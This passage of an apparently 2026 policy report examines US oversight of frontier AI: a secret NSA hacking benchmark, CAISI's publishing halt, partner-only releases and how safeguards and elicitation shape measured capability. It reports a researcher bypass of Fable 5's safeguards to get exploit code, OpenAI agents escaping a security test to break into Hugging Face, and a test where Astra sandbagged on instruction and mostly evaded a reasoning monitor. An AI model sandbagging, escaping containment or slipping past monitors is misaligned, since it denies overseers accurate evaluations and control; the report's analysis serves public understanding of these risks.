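A developer may also refuse to take part. The order sets no penalty for refusing, but Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation could become nearly compulsory, because refusing would risk a company's reputation and attract national security scrutiny. WilmerHale expects some of the order's provisions to appear in government contracts and procurement standards. The largest developers will probably cooperate because they want government customers and have reason to fear export controls. Small companies with no federal business face much less pressure, and foreign companies face even less.

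### Who should look first

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected to the order on the day Trump signed it. He argued that companies cannot refuse the label, even if they can refuse to hand over a model. "The NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest," he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quotes. The order supports both points, since it contains no appeal procedure and does not guarantee that a company will be told the result.

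His objection has less force before release than after. The NSA cannot run its benchmark on an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, so a company can in practice avoid the label by withholding the model. Once the model is on sale, the agency can test it like any other customer. The label also has few direct consequences under the order, apart from a request for early access and some provisions to help public bodies and infrastructure operators use covered models. It would matter much more if the government later tied contracts or export rules to it, because a company could then lose business over a score it had never seen.

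The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about errors. The NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, and no outside expert can notice a mistake. A flawed test could miss a dangerous model or flag an ordinary one, and neither the company nor the public could tell. The federation wants independent assessors with security clearances, which would allow some checking without publishing the test.

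Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that officials are treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and that this overshadows AI's risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. The benchmark fits his criticism because it measures only hacking ability.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and cyber defence. The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks and studies how foreign states attack them, so its staff can probably judge better than a civilian agency whether a model's exploit would work against a real target. A model like Mythos can also find flaws faster than people can repair them, so even a few weeks of early access may let defenders fix the worst ones before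 attackers have the same tool. Himes said the Commerce Department should also have a role.

The NSA has the same good reason as Scale AI to keep its test questions secret. But Scale still reported how well models did, and protecting the questions doesn't justify hiding everything else. Whether to disclose the threshold is harder to decide, because a company that knew it could aim for a score just below it. A hostile government could also use published scores to decide which model to steal. Despite these risks, the NSA could still tell a developer its own result in confidence.

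The NSA may also use the models it evaluates. It was already trying out versions of Mythos in August, and current and former officials told the New York Times that this included assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency with that job might prefer to leave some flaws unrepaired, or to say little about a model that is good at finding them. The order also makes the NSA a partner in a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, which gives it a reason to get flaws fixed. Nobody outside the government can see how the agency balances these aims.

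Cairncross defends the present arrangement by arguing that formal regulation of AI would be obsolete within 48 hours, and that the government and companies need a flexible structure for exchanging information. This is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, but it hardly justifies withholding the framework, which the White House could publish and revise as often as it liked.

### How much a 30-day preview can hide

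The effect on the public depends on whether the preview delays public release and on how long trusted partners have the model afterwards. The table uses two of the earlier rates, 14 points a year on the Epoch index and a time horizon that doubles every four months. It uses an assumed partner stage of two months, roughly the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the public release of Fable 5 in June.

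| Case | Added wait for the public | Index points | Horizon factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview runs alongside the company's own preparations | None | 0 | 1 |
| Preview adds 30 days | 1 month | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Preview adds 30 days, then partners have the model for two months | 3 months | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 90-day preview from the May draft, then the same partner stage | 5 months | 5.8 | 2.4 |

Even in the second case, the gap would be small and would not grow over time. While the government examines one model, the public uses the previous one, so the public stays about a month behind no matter how many models go through the process. The partner stage can hide considerably more than the preview, and the order does not limit it.

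The models that cross a hacking threshold may well be the ones that make sudden jumps, in which case a month's delay would hide much more progress in hacking. If one company delays a release, a rival's model can still show the public what AI can do. But if every leading American developer gives the government 30 days, the public would have to rely on open-weight and foreign models for that.

A model's existence also need not be secret during the preview. The order mentions nondisclosure requirements but does not forbid companies from announcing a model while officials test it, and developers often want the publicity.

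Test results can stay hidden for much longer, because the 30-day limit applies only to access and a classified score does not become public when the model goes on sale. Safeguards usually stop outsiders from measuring hacking ability, so an ordinary user could use a model for a year without learning that it had passed the NSA's threshold.

Officials can learn a good deal about an unreleased model's abilities without a formal preview, as a recent case shows. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a method that quantum computers might one day use against post-quantum encryption, the newer codes designed to resist them, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. The company had used unreleased Claude models to find the method and said it did not allow practical attacks, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Anthropic also said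 it had shared research with the US government, ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports.

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office confirmed that several AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but did not name the affected systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not yet give all the details.

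The public therefore knew that unreleased models had found something important about encryption, but could not tell how serious it was. Some secrecy was sensible, because fully describing a weakness before it was fixed could help attackers. But the hints also let people imagine something worse. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

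## What testers publish and what they withhold

Until the summer of 2026, the US testing centre published some of its results. In late 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After it was renamed CAISI, it reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Since June 2026 it has apparently published no test of a named model.

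### The instruction to stop

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The story, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials and that CAISI was still testing models internally. They also said the White House had told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A list of CAISI's news on NIST's website in early June fits this account, since it began with an evaluation from 1 May rather than the agreements announced four days later.

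A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross in the story but did not address the instruction. Some officials thought he and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work CAISI was already doing. Nobody in the story claimed that a CAISI report had helped an attacker.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from insecure Chinese models. Both of the CAISI evaluations he cited were of DeepSeek models, so they support publishing tests of rivals' models more than they support telling Americans what their own companies'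 models can do.

The halt in publishing was supposed to last while officials implemented the order. The White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework was complete, but three months later AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking for an explanation in August. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

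NIST, the centre's parent, has continued to publish other work. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. The incident practices that the centre issued with the NSA and CISA in October are guidance, not test results. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark comes closest to a new evaluation, but FedScoop reports that Scale, not the centre, ran those tests and released the figures. None of this is a CAISSI assessment of an unreleased American model, and AP's account implies that the centre has published none since the halt.

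The administration has also resisted explaining how its tests work. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, filed a freedom-of-information lawsuit and reached an agreement with the government in September. The National Cyber Director's office still declined to produce key documents about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

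### Three disclosures compared

Governments published three very different kinds of information about AI capabilities in 2026.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview | AI and cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | CAISI | UK AISI | US cyber director's office, NSA and CISA |
| Date | 1 May | April and May | 2 December |
| Could the public use the model? | Yes | No | Agencies named no model |
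| Main result | About 8 months behind the best public US models | Completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, then 6 of 10 | Discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use" |
| Could an outsider repeat the test? | Mostly | No | No |

The DeepSeek report is by far the most detailed. CAISI (2026) ran the model on nine benchmarks in five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the scores with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the chance that the model solves the task is

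*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

Under this formula, a given increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI scaled its results so that each additional 200 points triples the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error just under 30 points. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

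CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own benchmark results had put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek did not need to falsify its results to make the model look better. CAISI reproduced the company's reported result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where the model scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap was wider on hacking challenges, at an estimated 32% against 46%, and on a software test called PortBench, at 44% against 60%.

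Outsiders cannot fully check the eight-month figure, because CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps its tasks private. But CAISI also reported a result unfavorable to American companies, finding that DeepSeek's model cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

The eight-month gap is also only between public models. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since about early March, so DeepSeek V4 Pro was probably more than eight months behind the best American model in existence. DeepSeek may have had a better model in-house too. CAISI's testers had seen unreleased models that the chart left out.

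UK AISI published results for Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not use. In April it reported that the model had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in May it reported 6 of 10. The increase is weak evidence of improvement because each result comes from only ten runs. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, and if the underlying success rate had not changed, chance would produce a rise this large nearly one time in five.

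Even a real doubling in the share of runs finished might need only a small gain in reliability at each step. If every step succeeded or failed independently, a model that got 96.3% of steps right would finish 30% of its runs, and one that got 98.4% right would finish 60%. Real steps are not independent, since a model can go back and try something else, but long tasks do magnify small differences.

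These numbers showed legislators that a model could complete a long attack at least some of the time. They also included failed attempts, which OpenAI left out when it published its mathematical results. They did not show that the model could successfully attack a well-defended real network, and they contained no method an attacker could copy. UK AISI has since published results for GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters switched off, so the Mythos reports were not a one-off.

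The American cryptography statement gave much less detail. According to The Blaze's *Bitcoin price plummets* (2026), the agencies wrote that frontier models could solve "some of the most complex and previously unsolved problems" in mathematics and that this had consequences for digital security. They assessed the danger together with the companies that had reported the discoveries. They did not name the affected systems or give any technical requirements or timetable, as The Paypers (2026) points out.

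On the same day, the NSA issued its own advisory to operators of national security systems, which sounded more alarming. *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026) quotes both documents. The three agencies had jointly ruled out an immediate, widespread threat, but the NSA's advisory described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both can be true, because an intelligence agency has secrets that must stay safe for decades, and an enemy can record encrypted messages now and decode them later. But someone who read only one of the documents could easily misjudge the danger.

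Anthropic was much more specific about its own discovery. It named the two affected post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Its method would attack some of the mathematics behind them faster than earlier methods, but only with keys far longer than anyone uses. At real key sizes, it is far slower than existing attacks. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics both standards rely on, while three companion papers raised its confidence in a related kind. It had shown drafts to outside cryptographers.

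Anthropic's papers may not explain the government's warning. The agencies want everyone to move to the newer codes, and a theoretical weakness in those codes would be an odd reason to hurry. Companies may also have reported something about the older systems, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most of the internet. One hint is that the NSA told operators to find and remove unapproved encryption methods that are widely used to secure websites and software, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. This is still a guess, and outsiders can't confirm it or rule it out from the statement.

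Investors also had to guess. The Blaze reports that bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, fell by nearly 10% in the day after the statement, although it had already lost a third of its value over three months.

### How accurate reports can mislead

The choice of benchmarks can greatly change a model's estimated lag. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two months and CAISI's implied eight, although both sets of scores may have been accurate. CAISI guarded against biased selection in its own report by fixing its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. This stops an evaluator from choosing flattering tests, but the evaluator's superiors can still decide which reports it may publish.

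Suppose that a share *p* of an agency's tests produce alarming results. The agency publishes a fraction *a* of the alarming results and a fraction *r* of the reassuring ones. The share of published results that are alarming is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

If an agency tests ten models, finds three alarming, and publishes all seven reassuring results but only one alarming one, readers would put the alarming share at one in eight, or 12.5%, when it is really 30%. This can happen even if every report is accurate. If the agency is equally likely to publish alarming and reassuring results, the published share is right on average, however few results it publishes, so a small random sample can be less misleading than a large selective one.

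A complete halt in publishing is in one way safer than a partial one, because readers know they have learned nothing from the agency. If CAISI started publishing again but needed White House approval for each report, its silence about a model could mean that the model was harmless, that it was dangerous, or that nobody had tested it.

There is little evidence that American officials publish only good news. On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier AI would exceed industry expectations. They expected advanced hacking ability to become widely available within months. But CyberScoop notes that they cited no secret sources or methods for that conclusion, so readers could not tell whether the agencies had seen something new or were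 extrapolating from public models.

The clearer bias is in whose models get published scores. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre CAISI in 2025, it told the centre to assess both domestic and foreign systems, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI's last known evaluation before the halt was of a Chinese model. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation", or training their models on the outputs of American ones. For American models, the security agencies have mostly issued warnings without scores.

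An American legislator can therefore get DeepSeek's hacking score from the US government but has to get Anthropic's from the company itself or from the British government. Without an independent American measurement to compare with the company's claims, the legislator could err in either direction. Someone who distrusts company announcements as advertising may underrate American models, while someone who relies on official hints may overrate them.

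The halt probably hurt public knowledge of AI models' dangerous abilities more than public knowledge of their general ability. Epoch AI, METR and thousands of customers can measure how well a released model writes software. Few of them have the specialists, legal protection or access to versions without safeguards needed to test it on weapons or serious hacking, while CAISI often had all three.

### Which details need protection

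The case for long-term secrecy is strongest for test questions, because a test stops working once models have seen it. An agency can keep the questions secret for as long as it uses them and still publish the scores, as CAISI did with PortBench. Readers then have to trust the people who marked the test. One way to earn that trust is to reproduce a result that is already public, and CAISI did this with a result DeepSeek had published.

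An unrepaired software flaw is also a good reason for secrecy, but normally a temporary one. Once the maintainer has fixed the flaw and users have had time to install the update, publishing details of the flaw does much less harm and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. Until then, the agency can say how many flaws a model found without saying where they are.

Deciding when to disclose a weakness in encryption is harder, because replacing encryption takes years. Engadget reports that the White House has given federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to the newer codes, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. A rule that testers stay silent until everyone has repaired a weakness could hide a discovery for most of a decade. But if the companies found a practical way to break a widely used code, naming the code might help attackers more than it helped the many organisations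 that cannot replace it quickly. In mathematics, knowing that a solution exists can save a rival years of work, because the rival no longer has to wonder whether the search is hopeless.

That argument justifies withholding the method and perhaps the system's name. It is a weaker reason for not saying how many discoveries were made or whether independent cryptographers had checked the government's reassurance. Anthropic published its method after concluding that the method posed no practical threat. The agencies could say they are withholding something because it does pose a threat, although saying so would also give attackers some information. Segal thinks the cooperation between companies and government was a positive sign and blames AI hype and social media for much of the panic. But the agencies' vagueness also made it harder for calmer experts to show that the panic was unjustified.

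Overall scores fall somewhere in between. A criminal could use a high success rate on simulated attacks to choose which model to try to steal or jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards). Before a model's release, an agency may reasonably withhold its score until the developer has finished testing those safeguards. Waiting does little good once the developer has advertised the model's hacking ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Withholding the score then mostly keeps it from people who would have used it to check the developer's claims.

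None of these reasons applies to basic facts about the testing programme, such as how many models officials have tested and how many results they have withheld. Readers could use these facts to judge how selective the published record is, and publishing them would give an attacker almost nothing. CAISI gave its total, more than 40 evaluations, in the May announcement that the White House reportedly told it to take down.

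## Releases limited to chosen partners

A developer can announce a model and publish its scores but let only a few dozen organisations use it. Outsiders then know that the model exists and what the developer claims it can do, but they can't test it on their own problems or find out how often it fails. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a similar case in 2019, when OpenAI released the early language model GPT-2 in stages because it worried about disinformation. In 2026 developers restricted several models that were good at hacking, and in two of the four main cases the US government ordered or requested the limits.

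### Claude Mythos Preview, April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April with Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

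Anthropic published a lot about the model. The system card ran to 244 pages and was the first the company had published without also releasing the model commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A separate article by the company's security testers described how the model found and patched real flaws. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, but readers could not check that number while the details of unrepaired flaws stayed private. UK AISI's simulated attacks gave the public some measurements from outside the company.

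According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June, and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Anthropic wrote in the same post that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later, much sooner than the post would have led readers to expect, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that the US government and UK AISI had been helping to test for weeks.

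### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, which went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every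 model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic ran these tests while it was trying to get its product back on sale, so it had an interest in the result. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, came to a similar conclusion. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

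The administration described the dispute differently. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, and said its behaviour had damaged officials' trust. If that behaviour led to the controls, they are poor evidence of what Fable 5 could do. Someone who heard only that the government had pulled a model for security reasons could easily have concluded that the public version was exceptionally good at hacking, but its filters were designed to pass hacking requests to an older model.

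On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, blocked for longer. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that officials were wary of making the technology widely available even with Anthropic's filters. Officials apparently trusted a short list of users more than the safeguards.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had set conditions, including that Anthropic proactively look for security problems. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted more harmless coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing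 its assessments, so the public learned of its conclusion only through Anthropic.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, June and July

In early May, some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

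OpenAI complied on 26 June by giving about 20 unnamed customers access to GPT-5.6 Sol through its programming interface and its coding agent, but not in ChatGPT. The company published a system card and some scores in coding, biology and hacking, and said it would share more results at the general release. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into systems with known weaknesses, while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the browsers Firefox and Chromium, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working one. OpenAI therefore put it below "Critical", the top level on its own risk scale.

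In the same announcement, OpenAI objected to the process it was following. It said government-approved access should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI wanted to sell the model, but its point about defenders is fair. A hospital or small software company that isn't on the list has to protect itself with weaker tools.

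CAISI tested the model for the government, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on 9 July, after a 13-day delay. The Epoch index rises by an average of 14 points a year, or about half a point in 13 days.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This accurately describes Executive Order 14409, which does not require companies to get a licence. However, Lutnick had reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant agencies had tested and approved the model, and his department had just forced OpenAI's main rival to take two models offline. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had good reason to think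 that refusing would harm its business.

### GPT-6 Astra, September

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* (Financial Express) explains that the lower level, High, is for models that could make existing threats worse, while Critical is for those that could create new ways to cause serious harm. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release but would let only a small group of testers use the strongest hacking functions. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI was being especially careful because in July its agents had escaped a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts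 AI models.

OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. In a modified version that OpenAI's engineers wrote, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. But El Balad's *OpenAI تكشف تفاصيل Astra.. ذكاء اصطناعي قادر على اكتشاف ثغرات غير معروفة* points out that no outside body had confirmed the company's claims (UK AISI's results came later), and that OpenAI had not said who the testers were or how it would choose them. A perfect score also means the test was too easy to show how much better Astra was than a model with a nearly perfect score.

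OpenAI started the general rollout on 3 September, two days after the announcement. The hacking functions have apparently remained restricted. In the autumn, a comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed a score for GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted model, in Astra's column. GPT-6 Cyber is therefore probably a version of Astra.

| Model | What outsiders could read | Who could test it | How long the limits lasted |
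|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | System card, scores, examples of flaws | Glasswing partners, UK AISI | Never released; filtered successor after about two months |
| Fable 5 | Launch scores, Anthropic's tests of the reported bypass | Anyone for three days, then CAISI | 12 June to 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Launch scores | Glasswing partners for three days, then CAISI | No access until 26 June, chosen organisations after that |
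| GPT-5.6 Sol | System card, selected scores | About 20 customers, CAISI | 26 June to 9 July |
| Astra's hacking functions | Critical rating, ExploitBench result | Unnamed testers, UK AISI | Since September |

The strictness of a model's restrictions was a poor guide to how dangerous the model was. OpenAI rated Sol below Critical, yet ordinary customers could not use it at all for 13 days. Astra was much better at hacking, but ordinary customers could use everything except its strongest hacking functions almost immediately.

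### How organisations become trusted partners

Anthropic gave a general rule for choosing the organisations it added to Glasswing in June. Each had to make software where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Its announcement did not list the new members, so outsiders couldn't tell how it had applied the rule.

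The government was also involved in the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it shared names and officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Hiru News, which carried CNN's reporting, said the government approved access "customer by customer". In July CNBC reported that a new federal programme called Gold Eagle would decide which partners could join any model launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* says that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, now need government approval, although the White House called participation voluntary.

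The August framework was not published, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know either. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

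Security teams can now apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.2, and life scientists have a separate programme. Letting people apply is fairer than making them wait for an invitation. But the company doesn't mention government approval in its description of the programmes, so applicants cannot tell whether officials also help decide who gets access.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, complained in June that the administration was choosing who got new models company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Both objected to unfair access, but unclear selection also affects what the public learns. RUSI notes that trusted-partner status may be commercially valuable. A partner that wants to keep that status has a reason not to say publicly that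 a model is disappointing. There is no direct evidence that any partner has kept quiet for this reason, and Amazon, a Glasswing partner and an important backer of Anthropic, produced the report that led to the export controls.

### Underrating and overrating a closed model

Restricted release hides hacking ability much more than general ability. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on one test of scientific research. Someone who uses Fable 5.2 every day therefore has a good idea of how well Mythos 5.2 reasons, but not of how well it attacks a network.

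The published evidence on hacking is also hard to interpret. The total of ten thousand serious flaws depends on how hard the partners looked as well as on the model's skill. If they had already used the whole $100 million of credits, the computing would have cost $10,000 per flaw at list prices. Anthropic's announcement did not include an estimate of how many flaws an older model would have found with the same effort, so readers cannot tell how much of the total was due to Mythos Preview.

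RUSI mentions that some people thought the Mythos announcement was a publicity stunt. David Sacks, the investor who co-leads Trump's science and technology council, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" and worried everyone. But Sacks conceded that there was "some truth" in the claim that the model had advanced hacking skills.

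Later evidence supports Sacks's concession more than the idea of a stunt. UK AISI, which doesn't sell Mythos, saw it complete a long simulated attack in several runs. The NSA tried out versions of the model, which it would have had little reason to do if the claims were empty.

The sceptics have a better case if they mean the model was less exceptional than its closed release implied. OpenAI claimed comparable results on ExploitBench 80 days after the Mythos announcement. That was one test, run by a competitor, but it suggests that Anthropic's lead in hacking was only a few months. Anthropic never said the lead would last, and on 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

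RUSI warns that people may come to see early access as a mark of a better model. Anthropic has reported results from three tests on which that assumption would be wrong. Opus 5.5, which belongs to the company's ordinary range, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 also did better at rediscovering known software flaws and at designing proteins.

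Comparisons between companies are even less certain. In the same table, Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%, but the two companies' scores come from different tasks, according to a note under the table, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's model is better. Only government testers and customers approved by both companies can run both models on the same tasks to find out which is better.

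## Versions with fewer safeguards

Two people using the same underlying model can disagree about what it can do. When asked to write an exploit for a known software flaw, the model may refuse one person but give working code to another who has approved access. The person without that access may conclude that the model can't write the exploit, especially if a filter passes the request to an older model that does it badly.

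### How safeguards change what a user sees

According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Fable 5's cyber filters use a detector that monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. The detector passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. When Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps notify the user.

Users who see the notice know that they are no longer judging Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, one of the model's first safeguards deliberately weakened its answers to questions about building highly capable AI, and Anthropic didn't tell users. By 11 June, two days after launch, Anthropic had switched to a visible fallback. Before then, an AI researcher could have tried the model and honestly reported that it was mediocre at AI research.

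Limits can also differ between users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a setting that makes the model more cautious with people the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Users under 18 also get stricter limits.

Refusals can also lower test scores. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra got 38 right and 6 wrong, and refused or only partially answered the other 16. Its score was 63.33%, compared with 80% for experts, but rose to 90% when OpenAI counted those 16 as correct. Astra would have scored about 70% if it had guessed at random on the 16, and about 86% if it had done as well on them as on the other 44. The test therefore doesn't show whether Astra beats the experts. On OpenAI's three other tests for the same level of risk, this correction did not move Astra across the threshold.

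### Elicitation

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability. It includes removing refusals and giving the model better instructions, more tools, more computing time, more attempts or extra training for the task.

More attempts can make a large difference. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* tries is

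1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, and almost always in fifty. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. It is easy to check whether an exploit works, but someone with fifty proposed scientific theories still has to work out which one is right.

Tools help some models more than others. In Anthropic's results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, tools raised Mythos 5's score from 59.0% to 64.5% and GPT-5.5's from 41.4% to 52.2%. The gap between the two models shrank from 17.6 points to 12.3. On ExploitBench, prompting Mythos 5 to continue whenever it gave up early made less difference, raising the average number of attack stages it reached from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16.

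UK AISI found in mid-2026 that raising the limit on computing changed both how capable AI agents appeared in tests and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. Results also depend on which copy of a model is tested. After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint (a copy saved later in training), which became the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated attacks. A tester who had only the earlier copy would have underrated the model, even with every safeguard off.

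A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI then also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

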